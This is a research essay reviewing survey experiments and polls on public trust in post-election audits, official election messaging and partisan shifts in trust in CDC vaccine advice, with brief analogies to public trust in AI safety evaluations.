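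The audits that made national news did not follow the procedures above, though politicians called them audits. In Arizona, the Republican-controlled state Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a cybersecurity company, to review the 2020 ballots from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Wisconsin, the Republican speaker of the state Assembly hired Michael Gableman, a former state Supreme Court justice, to investigate the election there. Republicans had lost both states, and officials had already certified the results. Cyber Ninjas had about 2.1 million ballots counted by hand and reported, in September 2021, a slightly larger lead for Biden than the official one. Gableman looked for misconduct in how officials had run the election and did not recount the ballots. The speaker dismissed him in August 2022.

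Arizona Democrats attacked the Cyber Ninjas review as partisan from early on, and Gableman's investigation soon became a party dispute too. Cyber Ninjas ended up confirming Biden's victory, but this does not seem to have restored audits' credibility with Democrats. In an Emory University undergraduate thesis, *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, Gerenday (2022) analyzed a survey experiment and found that audits, especially partisan ones, could lower confidence, particularly among Democrats and people whose candidate had won. Gerenday concluded that some voters had come to see audits as a way for the losing party to overturn an election. An undergraduate thesis is weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with a warning in MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Voter Trust* (2023) that some efforts to promote trust may backfire.

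### Mentioning an audit, and describing one

The MIT experiments are the most detailed evidence on which kinds of audit people believe. Jaffe and colleagues, including Charles Stewart, had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 Americans. The survey took place in the week of February 27, 2023, according to a conference poster, *What Effect Do Audits Have on Voter Confidence*.

In one experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. A random quarter of them read nothing more. The other groups read one of these additions:

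- officials had conducted audits, and none had changed the outcome;
- the same, except that one state had found a 0.02 percent difference in the vote total;
- the same, except that the difference was 1 percent.

Participants then rated their confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, that the election was accurate and secure, and that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

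Merely mentioning audits did not raise any of the three ratings. In 2012, however, Traugott and Conrad reported that telling people about an audit did raise their trust. Perhaps the intervening years of fraud claims made hearing about an audit less reassuring. Many people in the comparison group may also have assumed that the election had been audited, since nobody told them otherwise.

People who were given a number for the difference, either 0.02 percent or 1 percent, were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, by about 0.06 on the researchers' scale. They were not measurably more confident on the other two questions. News of errors can raise confidence if people expected more of them, as someone would who thinks that officials miscount one ballot in twenty.

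Party mattered far more than any of this. Among people who had read nothing about audits, Democrats were about 0.45 more confident than Republicans that the right candidate had won, a gap roughly seven times the effect of the numbers. The 1 percent version raised confidence almost entirely among independents, by about 0.22. Confidence rose by only 0.02 among Democrats and 0.03 among Republicans.

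People do care about large errors. A separate question described a candidate who had won by 1,000 votes and an audit that had changed the count by 10, 100 or 500 votes. Confidence was a little lower at 100 votes than at 10. The drop from 10 to 500 was about three times as large, although even a 500-vote error would not have changed the winner.

### Which audits people prefer

The other main experiment was a conjoint. Each participant saw three pairs of imaginary counties and chose the county in each pair whose election results deserved more confidence. The counties differed at random in the size of the audit, who carried it out, the number of errors, what happened to the results, who won, and whether the race was for president or school board.

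The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a county. The figures for everyone include independents.

| Feature of the county | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit results posted publicly, not kept from the public | +22 | +24 | +23 |
| Audit results given to the media, not kept from the public | +18 | +19 | +17 |
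| Audit of 10 percent of ballots, not 1 percent | +15 | +12 | +18 |
| Difference of 100 ballots, not 0 | +1 | −4 | +7 |
| Audit by an outside contractor, not local officials | +3 | −5 | +12 |
| Republican winner, not a Democrat | −2 | −14 | +15 |

Publishing the results had the largest effect, and the parties barely differed on it. In both parties, it even mattered more than having one's own candidate win. This is surprising, given how much confidence swings after real elections. The method is probably part of the reason, since participants saw only six facts and had no stake in either county, unlike voters whose candidate has just lost the presidency.

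Larger audits also raised trust among members of both parties, as the reaction to small samples in Dalela's study would suggest. An audit of 5 percent of ballots raised trust about half as much as an audit of 10 percent. Respondents weren't told how many ballots an audit needs at a given margin, so their preference for larger samples could lower trust in a risk-limiting audit of a lopsided race, which can be statistically sound with a small sample.

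The number of errors, from 0 to 100 ballots, made no consistent difference, so officials seem to have little to fear from publishing the small discrepancies that audits normally find. Republicans preferred counties with a discrepancy of 100 ballots to counties with none. People who expect many mistakes may be suspicious of an audit that finds none, but with this many comparisons, one odd result could easily be chance.

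### Who should do the checking

Republicans were 12 points more likely to choose a county if an outside contractor, rather than local officials, audited its election, while Democrats were 5 points less likely. Independents also preferred the contractor. The average effect across all respondents was 3 points in the contractor's favor, which obscures the 17-point gap between the parties. Neither party distinguished much between state and local officials.

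Jaffe and colleagues attribute the split to the reviews in Arizona and Wisconsin, from which they think people learned, through party leaders, what an outside audit was and which party it favored. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as is Gerenday's finding that partisan audits lowered Democrats' confidence. But Jaffe's team had no comparable survey from before 2021 and did not ask participants what they knew about either review. The split could also have arisen without Cyber Ninjas or Gableman. Republicans had spent two years hearing that the officials who ran the 2020 election could not be trusted, while Democrats had been defending those officials. That alone might make an outsider look better to Republicans and worse to Democrats.

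The survey also did not say who had hired the "outside contractor", so it is unclear whom respondents pictured. The phrase covers both a company hired by one party's legislators and an accounting firm that both parties had agreed on, and Democrats might object only to the first. The word "independent" is ambiguous in the same way when it describes reviewers who test AI models.

If the Arizona and Wisconsin explanation is right, two well-publicized cases were enough to make a routine administrative choice partisan. But Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of the general questions about audits, and a large majority of participants agreed that audits are effective at detecting counting errors. About half did not know how many states conduct them. People seem to have picked up a view about contractors without forming one about audits in general.

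These figures come from a conference working paper, and the elections were hypothetical. The presidential race won by a Democrat would have reminded most participants of 2020, but none of them had just watched their side lose the county in question. *Trust in the Count*, a revised version by Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues that *Public Opinion Quarterly* has accepted, keeps the main results and concludes that audits increase trust. That is generous, since mentioning an audit had no effect in the experiment. It is fairer to say that audits can increase trust when officials publish them and people see what was in them.

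### Published summaries and ballot images

More recent experiments have shown people material from real audits. For The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, researchers from four universities surveyed more than 6,000 Americans between October 25 and November 4, 2024. Some saw a graphic explaining how one jurisdiction had audited its votes, some saw a graphic with the results, and some saw both. A control group saw a graphic about recycling.

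Every version raised confidence in elections in the jurisdiction that had done the audit. The step-by-step account of the process raised it most, and the results alone raised it least. This agrees with the MIT finding that people care more about how auditors work than about what they find. Independents responded more than Democrats or Republicans did, as they had to the 1 percent figure in the MIT survey. If people without a party are the most open to audit evidence, publishing it could raise average confidence without much changing the gap between the parties.

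The gains were also limited to the jurisdiction whose audit people saw, and did not extend to elections in their own area, their state or the country. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for other kinds of election information in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*. Confidence typically rises only in the county or state that the material is about. They also found that three posters about election security had no effect in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a picture about safeguards is not enough by itself. The audit summaries may have worked because they contained real data or because they explained the steps, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

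A team at Florida State University has an online dashboard for Leon County, which includes Tallahassee, that shows audit results and images of individual ballots. The team first processes the images to protect voters' privacy. Anyone who doubts the count can look at ballots instead of relying on an auditor. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, tested the dashboard on 2,439 people who had voted in Florida in 2024. One group saw the dashboard, another saw their own county's audit report, and a control group saw neither. The researchers expected the dashboard to raise Floridians' confidence in their own counties and in the state, but not in other states. They conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence, that the format matters and that interactive dashboards show promise.

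The better evidence so far indicates that learning about an audit in one place does not raise confidence in counts elsewhere, yet people are most doubtful about votes in distant places. A Republican in Ohio who distrusts the count in Philadelphia would have to see Philadelphia's audit, and a summary of Ohio's would not help. Thousands of local offices would each have to publish a good account of their own audit and reach people who live elsewhere. The Elections Group's survey also ended the day before the 2024 election, so it could not test whether the confidence it produced would last once people knew who had won.

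## Messages and messengers that raised trust in elections

Besides telling a doubtful public about audits, election officials can explain how they check signatures or test machines, and can ask someone the doubters already trust to vouch for the result. Since 2020, researchers have tested both kinds of message on tens of thousands of people, mostly in online surveys.

Prebunking means giving people accurate information before they meet a false claim. Someone who already knows how officials verify mail ballots may be harder to convince that thousands of fake ones got through. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for prebunking's popularity. Inventing false claims is much easier than rebutting them one at a time, and a false claim can leave some doubt even in people who accept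 the correction. Some versions add a forewarning that somebody may try to mislead the reader.

The effect of an endorsement depends on who gives it. A Republican governor who certifies a Democrat's victory gains nothing politically, so Republicans may find the governor more believable than a journalist or a Democrat.

### Prebunking compared with endorsements

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods. In the weeks before the 2022 midterms, they randomly assigned 3,772 Americans to read one of three sets of five short articles. The credible source set described Republicans who had accepted Joe Biden's 2020 victory, including judges, governors and Donald Trump's attorney general. The prebunking set included a forewarning and explained safeguards in the coming election, in text adapted from the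 website of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The control set covered sauces, hiking and other unrelated subjects.

In the control group, 72 percent of participants said that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 76 percent of those who read the Republicans' endorsements and 75 percent of those who read about the safeguards. The differences were larger among Republican participants, of whom 32.5 percent accepted Biden's victory in the control group, 43.8 percent after reading the endorsements, and 38.5 percent after reading about the safeguards. It is a little surprising that reading about the safeguards changed views of the 2020 election, because those safeguards were for 2022.

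The team repeated the experiment on 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the country's Congress. Among the third of participants who felt warmest toward Bolsonaro, 20 percent of the control group were confident in the 2022 election, compared with about 28 percent of those who read either statements by his allies or an explanation of the safeguards. Across the whole sample, the explanation, a form of prebunking, did better than the statements on four of six measures. Carey and colleagues suspect that the Brazilian statements were weaker than the American ones because they dated from just after the vote, while the American ones could cite finished court cases and a detailed report by senior Republicans.

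In January 2023, a further experiment with about 2,000 of the Americans tested prebunking with and without the forewarning. The share who believed false claims about elections was 19.5 percent in the control group, 12.3 percent with the forewarning and 10.6 percent without it. Among Republicans, the corresponding shares were 41.3, 24.4 and 19.7 percent. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, suggests in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that warning people about deception can make them suspicious of the message. The results for the two versions were mostly too similar to confirm this, but prebunking clearly didn't need the forewarning to work.

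The same experiment also showed that people can become better informed without becoming more trusting. Belief in false claims fell by more than a third, yet about 87 percent of people in every group were confident in the 2022 count. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* (Carey, Chun and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from debunking fraud claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor. People stopped believing those claims, but their general confidence in elections did not change.

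### Videos from election officials

In *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (2025), Gaudette, Hill and colleagues tested ten existing video messages from election officials on 8,338 people just after the 2022 midterms. Participants in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County saw either a local message or a car commercial. The local messages raised trust in their own state's elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale, ranging from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas, where one of the two videos was a Fox News interview with the secretary of state.

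Gaudette and colleagues point out that 0.12 is about a fifth of the difference in trust between Democrats and Republicans. This does not mean that a video closes a fifth of the gap. In a second experiment, with videos from Virginia and Maricopa County, Arizona, the effects did not differ measurably by party. A message that raises trust equally among Democrats and Republicans leaves the gap unchanged, unless only Republicans watch it.

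The Virginia video introduced local election clerks and appealed to patriotism but gave little information about procedures, while the Maricopa video explained the safeguards in detail. Both raised trust in other states' elections by about 0.05 points, although the detailed one may have done slightly more to reduce belief in fraud. None of these experiments included a badly run election, and a warm video with few facts might raise trust in one of those too. A company could make an equally appealing video about its AI safety evaluations, and viewers would be even less able to find out whether the tests were good.

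Lockhart and colleagues studied the suspicion that grows when vote counting is slow. In a spring 2023 experiment with nearly 10,000 Americans, they told half that news organizations had taken six days to call Arizona's 2022 election for governor. Before that, half had watched a 40-second video in which the Arizona secretary of state's office explained why accurate counting takes time.

| Percentage who trusted Arizona's elections | Not told of the delay | Told of the delay |
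|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the video | 66.7 | 60.2 |
| Had seen the video | 69.1 | 64.1 |

News of the delay lowered trust by 6.5 points, even with no mention of fraud, and the video restored about 4 of those points. The abstract's claim that the video "more than makes up for" the loss is too generous. Trust fell by 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats when they learned of the delay, but the video also raised Republicans' trust by 7.5 points. Because everyone read that the Democrat had won, the experiment can't show whether Republicans dislike all slow counts or only those that end in defeat.

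In *Restoring Trust in US Elections through Effective Election Administrator Messaging*, Brown, Hale and colleagues (2024) started from the puzzle that trust in the 2020 election stayed low even though election offices had put out a great deal of accurate information. A 2022 conference poster from the project describes a survey experiment with about 5,500 people. Participants saw a tweet that presented election officials as neighbors, rule followers or experienced professionals, or one that presented voting as a civic duty. The control group saw a tweet about French fries. Boudreau and colleagues count the study among those with promising results.

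The focus groups held before the survey suggest why official information often fails to persuade people. Participants liked officials who were local or seemed relatable, but the officials best known within the profession meant nothing to them. The hashtag "#TrustedInfo" lowered trust unless people knew the messenger and shared the messenger's party. Some older white participants also reacted badly to neutral messages from a Black man. The researchers held only five small groups, mostly of white women they had recruited through election offices' social media, so these findings are tentative at best.

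### Own-party politicians or neutral officials

Clayton and Willer (2023), in *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections*, found that Republicans trusted elections more after seeing politicians from their own party affirm the 2020 result. But Gaudette and colleagues cite an experiment by Wuttke and colleagues in which messages from two prominent Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger, had no effect. This may be because neither man was very popular with Trump's supporters by then.

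The American experiment by Carey and colleagues is the fairest comparison, because the same people could have received either message. Endorsements from Republican politicians raised Republicans' acceptance of Biden's victory by 11 points, and prebunking raised it by 6. On the other measures, across the whole sample, the two messages usually had similar effects. The politicians seem to have been more effective mainly on the one fact they were vouching for.

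Politicians willing to contradict their party are also hard to recruit. As Carey and colleagues note, a politician who does so on a heated question tends to lose standing with the party's voters, along with the credibility that made the endorsement useful. Election officials don't have that problem. When Gaudette and colleagues asked a national sample whom they trusted to judge the fairness of elections, 50 percent chose state and local election officials, and only 17 percent chose the leaders of their own party.

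Federal officials may be less persuasive than state ones. Just before the 2024 election, Boudreau and colleagues showed 3,551 people one of several versions of a video by the federal Election Assistance Commission. The versions were the same except that some carried the name and map of California, Idaho or Iowa. People who saw a state's version trusted that state's elections 0.16 points more than people who saw the national version. Part of the difference may come from seeing the state on the screen rather than from preferring its officials.

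The Trump administration has since removed the web page that supplied the American prebunking articles, according to Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*. The facts on it were still usable, but they no longer had the backing of a neutral federal agency. Anyone relying on a federal agency to explain AI safety evaluations would run the same risk of losing their source at each change of administration.

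### The most distrustful, and how long the effects lasted

In the experiments by Carey and colleagues, the messages often had the largest effects among Republicans, Trump or Bolsonaro supporters, and people who had believed most in fraud. This is partly because 61 percent of the American participants had already given the most trusting possible answer about Biden's victory and could not move higher. Still, the results are good evidence that distrustful people do not simply reject such messages.

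Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) tested a far more demanding intervention in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. In the four days before the 2024 election, they assigned 871 conservative Republicans to study either election integrity or the three branches of government. The election course had about 24 modules on topics such as ballot custody and noncitizen voting, with quizzes and an AI tutor. It debunked false claims by both Democrats and Republicans. Participants earned bonuses for correct answers, but not for changing their minds.

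On a 100-point scale, the course raised belief in the integrity of American elections by about 10 points compared with the control group, and by about 15 among people who started below the midpoint. Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the differences had shrunk to 3.6 and 4.5 points. The researchers had screened out people who did not want to take part in a long study, and they paid the rest an average of $8.85. Few skeptical voters would take such a course unpaid, as Stagnaro and colleagues more or less acknowledge.

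There is less evidence that shorter messages have lasting effects. When Carey and colleagues surveyed their American participants again in December 2022 and January 2023, most effects of the endorsements were too small to detect, though some effects of prebunking on beliefs about fraud were still detectable. But only 54 percent of participants remained by January, and the later estimates were not measurably different from the original ones. The endorsements' effects may have faded, or the smaller sample may have made them harder to detect.

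### One message in a survey, and a real campaign

Survey experiments may overstate how much these messages would raise trust during a campaign. Participants read or watch one message attentively, often because they have to answer a question about it, and then report their views within minutes. During a campaign, the same message would have to compete with talk radio, cable television and the candidates. Nathan Walter, a communications scholar who admired the study by Carey and colleagues, told Scientific American, "Eating one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had."

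In partial reply, Carey and colleagues argue that nearly all their American participants must already have encountered fraud claims by late 2022, so the messages had to counteract years of exposure. Gaudette and colleagues make a similar point about surveying people while the midterms were still in the news. They acknowledge that they don't know how long the effects last or how well the videos would work if someone directly rebutted them, but they expect trust to rise if people hear more from officials and less from those alleging fraud.

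Several of the same researchers then tested the effect of a rebuttal in *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*. Before the 2024 election, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people a federal video about election security, a video of Trump alleging fraud, the security video followed by the Trump video, or neither. The security video raised trust even when Trump's claims came straight after it. A week later, the researchers found no effect of either video. This is discouraging for election officials, but it also suggests that the effect of a single fraud claim fades just as fast, and that repetition matters for both sides.

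Most people may not hear much from either side. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined survey answers with records of what people looked at online. They found that most Trump supporters encountered little content of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Walter's comparison to a diet of cheeseburgers therefore seems exaggerated, at least online, though people may still hear claims of fraud on television or from friends. The finding also means that few of these supporters would come across a correction.

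In October 2023, Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues wrote in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* that researchers knew little about what messages do in the real world. In 2024, Thad Kousser, who had also worked on the official videos, studied a campaign aimed at roughly 148,000 voters around Houston whom a computer model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust elections. From late September, about half were assigned online videos, text messages, cable television spots, display ads and postcards about how officials protect Texas elections. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that a survey of about 6,400 of these voters, a month in, found no rise in general confidence and no fall in the belief that noncitizens often vote. Trust in voting by mail may have risen slightly.

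This is the best evidence on the objection, and it mostly supports it. The official videos had worked best in Texas in a survey. Fading probably doesn't explain the result, because voters were surveyed while the campaign was still running. Many of them may never have really looked at the ads, or the presidential campaign may have drowned the ads out.

*Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports an earlier field experiment on 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterms. A message about how both parties oversee elections raised trust by 5 points, but it also cut turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured moderates saw less need to vote. The message may have raised trust where the Houston campaign did not because its audience was not limited to likely skeptics. Election officials can truthfully say that both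 parties watch the count, but hardly anyone who tests AI models could say the same about their own work.

### Compared with a change of winner

The effects of even the successful messages look small compared with the effect of an election result. Carey and colleagues cite figures showing that Trump supporters' confidence in the national count fell from 56 to 28 percent after the 2020 election. The table compares that fall, and the rise in 2024, with the effects of messages on Republicans. The questions differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

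| What happened | Whose trust, and in what | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Biden won in 2020 | Trump supporters, in the national count | −28 |
| Trump won in 2024 | Republicans, in the national count | +28 |
| Articles quoting Republicans | Republicans, in Biden's victory | +11 |
| Video on slow counting | Republicans, in Arizona's elections | +7.5 |
| Articles on safeguards | Republicans, in Biden's victory | +6 |

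Similarly, the official videos raised trust by an average of less than a quarter of what Trump supporters gained, on a similar scale, when he won in 2024. The supporters' gain lasted for months and didn't depend on persuading anyone to watch a video.

Most of these experiments also date from a time when Republicans trusted elections less than Democrats did. Stagnaro and colleagues leave open whether an intensive course would work as well on Democrats whose candidate has lost. A little evidence suggests that shorter messages might work on them. In 2022, Democrats in Texas and Georgia had just lost the main statewide races, and Gaudette and colleagues found no consistent sign that they responded to the messages differently from anyone else.

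## Vaccine advice after control of the government changed

Unlike an election, federal vaccine advice doesn't decide which party wins power. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get it. Career scientists do most of the work at both agencies, but the president chooses their heads. Control passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025, and the second time the new leaders changed the advice. Polls from those years show what can happen to trust in a safety judgment when the parties fight over the agency that issues it.

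### Trust in the CDC since 2020

The dispute over COVID-19 vaccines began before one was available. In early September 2020, the CDC told states to prepare to distribute a vaccine by November 1, two days before the presidential election. KFF (2020), a health policy research organization, polled people that week and found that 85 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans worried that the Trump administration would pressure the FDA into approving a vaccine too soon. Yet half of Democrats said they would take a free, approved vaccine before the election, while 60 percent of Republicans said they would not. Many people who doubted the approval process were apparently still willing to take an approved vaccine.

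Republicans also lost trust in the CDC while their own president controlled it. The share of Republicans who trusted it for information about the coronavirus fell from 90 percent in April 2020 to 60 percent that September. Neither party had lost an election in between, but Trump had spent months publicly contradicting government scientists, so a party cue is a more likely explanation than an election loss. The table continues KFF's series and shows the percentage who trusted the CDC "a great deal" or "a fair amount". From 2023 on, the question was about vaccines rather than the coronavirus.

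| KFF survey | President | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Trump | 74 | 60 | +14 |
| September 2023 | Biden | 88 | 40 | +48 |
| April 2025 | Trump | 70 | 51 | +19 |
| September 2025 | Trump | 64 | 39 | +25 |
| January 2026 | Trump | 55 | 43 | +12 |

The Biden-era gap extended to vaccination plans, with 70 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans expecting in September 2023 to get that autumn's COVID-19 vaccine (BenefitsPRO, 2023). Trust in the FDA was just as divided, and by April 2025 it had shifted in the same way, falling from 86 to 67 percent among Democrats (NewsNation, *Fewer than half of Americans trust FDA, CDC to do their job*) and rising from 42 to 52 percent among Republicans (Health Populi, 2025).

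By then Trump had made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, his health secretary. Later in 2025, Kennedy fired the outside experts who advise the CDC on vaccines and chose a new committee that included vaccine critics. The White House soon dismissed the CDC's director too (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In January 2026, the CDC announced that it now recommended routine childhood vaccination against 11 diseases, down from 17.

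None of the three patterns of distrust fits KFF's figures on its own. The gap between the parties was much wider under Biden than under Trump, so it changes with who holds power, but it never reversed. Between September 2020 and January 2026, both with Trump in office, trust fell by 19 points among Democrats and 17 among Republicans, so the gap hardly changed. Trust seems to have fallen in every party, and also to shift when power changes hands. KFF found that by July 2026 similar shares of the two parties trusted the CDC or the FDA for health information. This was mainly because trust among Democrats had fallen to the Republicans' level.

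Republicans' trust in the CDC rose by 11 points between 2023 and April 2025, by which time their party controlled the government, but the gain was gone by September. In that month's poll, KFF (2025) found that 67 percent of Republicans trusted Kennedy for vaccine information and only 39 percent trusted the agency he oversaw. By contrast, Republicans' confidence in the vote count had jumped by 28 points within days of Trump's victory in 2024. Their distrust of the CDC seems more likely to come from damage the pandemic did to the agency's reputation among Republicans, which new management could not quickly repair, than from the party's preference for small government. PBS quotes Brian Castrucci, head of the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, as saying that this preference makes such distrust unsurprising, but nine in ten Republicans trusted the CDC in April 2020, when the party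 also favored small government.

### A poll in which the gap reversed

*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92 to 34 percent between spring 2025 and spring 2026, while the Republican share rose from 63 to 67 percent. A 29-point Democratic lead in trust became a 33-point Republican lead, a larger swing than any that followed an election.

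The two polls define Democrats differently. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), the press release for its survey, Harvard counted people who lean toward a party as members, whereas KFF's January figures count them as independents. This difference can't account for much of the gap between KFF's 55 percent and Harvard's 34. To produce the whole gap, leaners would have to make up almost 40 percent of Harvard's Democrats, and none of them could trust the CDC.

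A third poll, by Ipsos and Axios, asked about the federal government's childhood vaccine recommendations in March 2026, the month Harvard began interviewing. Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump* reports that 66 percent of Democrats trusted them, down from 81 percent the previous June. The Ipsos and Harvard results may differ because Democrats thought of familiar shots when Ipsos asked about childhood vaccines, and of Kennedy when Harvard asked about the CDC's advice in general, but that is a guess. All three polls show Democrats losing trust, but they differ on whether the partisan gap reversed.

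### A response to party, or to the advice?

Voters who lose confidence in a count after their candidate loses have usually learned nothing new about the counting, but Democrats who lost confidence in the CDC had learned something new about its advice. In November 2025, the agency removed a statement from its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. In its place, the agency wrote that the evidence did not support this statement because research had not ruled out a link. Decades of research support the old statement, and the American Medical Association and other medical bodies condemned the change. The advice had become less trustworthy, so even a careful reader with no party should have trusted it less.

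In the Harvard poll, independents' trust in the CDC's recommendations fell by 30 points in a year, about half the Democratic fall, although independents had moved little after recent elections. The timing also differed from election night, because Democratic trust collapsed after the new leaders had acted. In spring 2025, 76 percent of Democrats told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that they expected to lose trust in federal health recommendations over the next four years, but 92 percent still trusted the CDC's. KFF's figures suggest that some of the fall came earlier, since Democratic trust was already down 18 points from its 2023 level by April 2025. In the Harvard poll, 57 percent of Republicans expected to gain trust, but a year later their trust had barely changed.

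Still, most people cannot have been reacting to the details. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people days after the website changed and asked which statement about autism was now on it. Twenty percent chose the new statement, 19 percent chose the old one, and half were not sure. KFF (2026) found that half of adults had heard little or nothing about the shorter vaccine schedule. Many people must have been judging the CDC by its leaders or by what others said about it.

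Kennedy had predicted that the new schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard of it, 14 percent told KFF that it raised their trust in federal health agencies and 53 percent said it lowered their trust. Among Democrats who knew of the change, 80 percent said it lowered their trust. About half of Republicans who knew of it said it made no difference, so the agencies gained little trust even among people whose party had made the change.

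The firing of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics is a useful comparison because the bureau's work continued unchanged under new leadership. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day and alleged without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Her deputy took over, and the same staff kept compiling the figures by the same methods. A Democrat who trusted the figures less afterward would have been reacting to political pressure on the bureau, while a Republican could have concluded either that they had always been false or that Trump had now fixed them. Trump had made a claim like the second in 2017, when his press secretary relayed his view that jobs figures might have been phony in the past but were now very real. Separating reactions to the firing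 from older doubts would require asking members of both parties the same question before and after August 2025, not just in a single poll afterward.

### The rival advisers

Other bodies soon began issuing their own vaccine advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional association for children's doctors, broke with the CDC in August 2025 by recommending COVID-19 vaccines for children under two. It later published a full childhood schedule that kept the vaccines the CDC had dropped. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to give joint advice, and some northeastern states formed a similar group. Most of the states involved had Democratic governors. Seven medical associations also sued over the federal changes, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports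 that a judge in Boston temporarily blocked the changes.

KFF's September 2025 poll measured trust in the rival sources by party. The table gives the percentage who trusted each source for reliable information about vaccines.

| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own doctor | 95 | 75 | +20 |
| The AAP (parents only) | 89 | 54 | +35 |
| The AMA | 83 | 47 | +36 |
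| The CDC | 64 | 39 | +25 |
| Their state's officials | 57 | 37 | +20 |
| Kennedy | 13 | 67 | −54 |

In both parties, more people trusted the AMA than the CDC, by 19 points among Democrats and 8 points among Republicans. A rival can therefore be more trusted than the official body in both parties and still have a larger partisan gap in trust. If several organizations test the same AI model, as some have proposed, the one with the highest average trust may not have the smallest gap between the parties.

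Annenberg asked people whose recommendation on a vaccine's safety they would accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed. Democrats preferred the AMA by 43 percent to 18, and Republicans by 31 to 13. Fewer than half in either party chose the AMA, so Annenberg's managing director of survey research overstated the result by saying that most people in each party sided with it. Thirty-two percent of Republicans would accept neither body's advice, compared with 8 percent of Democrats. Conflicting advice gives people who distrust experts in general a reason to ignore all of them.

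People were more likely to trust their state's officials on vaccines when the governor belonged to their own party. Among Democrats, 66 percent trusted them under a Democratic governor and 42 percent under a Republican one. Among Republicans, 47 percent did under a Republican governor and 27 percent under a Democratic one. Moving the advice to the states therefore partly reproduced the national pattern within each state. Sixty-four percent of Democrats, but only 28 percent of Republicans, supported states recommending vaccines that federal agencies did not.

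The rivals do not appear to have restored trust. In the year that Harvard found trust in the CDC collapsing, trust in state health departments fell from 80 to 66 percent and in local ones from 82 to 70. State and local departments ended up much more trusted than the CDC only because they had lost less trust. The rivals did keep available a source of standard medical advice that most Democrats and about half of Republican parents were willing to believe. But the surveys did not measure trust in the AAP or the state alliances before and after those groups started competing with the CDC, so they can't show whether the competition itself widened the partisan divide.

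### How close the parallel with AI is

Vaccine advice is in several ways a closer precedent for AI evaluation than a vote count. It is a technical judgment about safety that few people can check, and an election does not determine which side it favors. The people in charge of it change with the president, as they do at the federal AI testing center. New leaders can also change the standard for the advice, while changing how votes are added up would be much harder.

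But people are more familiar with vaccines than with AI evaluations. Nearly every adult has had some, most parents have watched their children get them, and doctors have used the main childhood vaccines for decades. That familiarity seems to sustain confidence in the vaccines even when people distrust the CDC. In January 2026, when 43 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC on vaccines, at least 80 percent in each party were confident that the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were safe for children. Confidence in such long-standing vaccines was still high in both parties in October, according to KFF (2026), after Trump had signed an executive order calling for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots.

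CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides* reports that Republican support for requiring schoolchildren to have the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 52 percent. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes falling childhood vaccination rates and a major return of measles.

The COVID-19 vaccine had no such record when it arrived during a political fight. In January 2026, 79 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were confident that it was safe for children, a gap of 51 percentage points. A new AI model is more like that vaccine than like the polio shot, because developers replace their models every few months and no model builds up decades of safe use. People who stop believing the testers also have no equivalent of a family doctor to ask instead.

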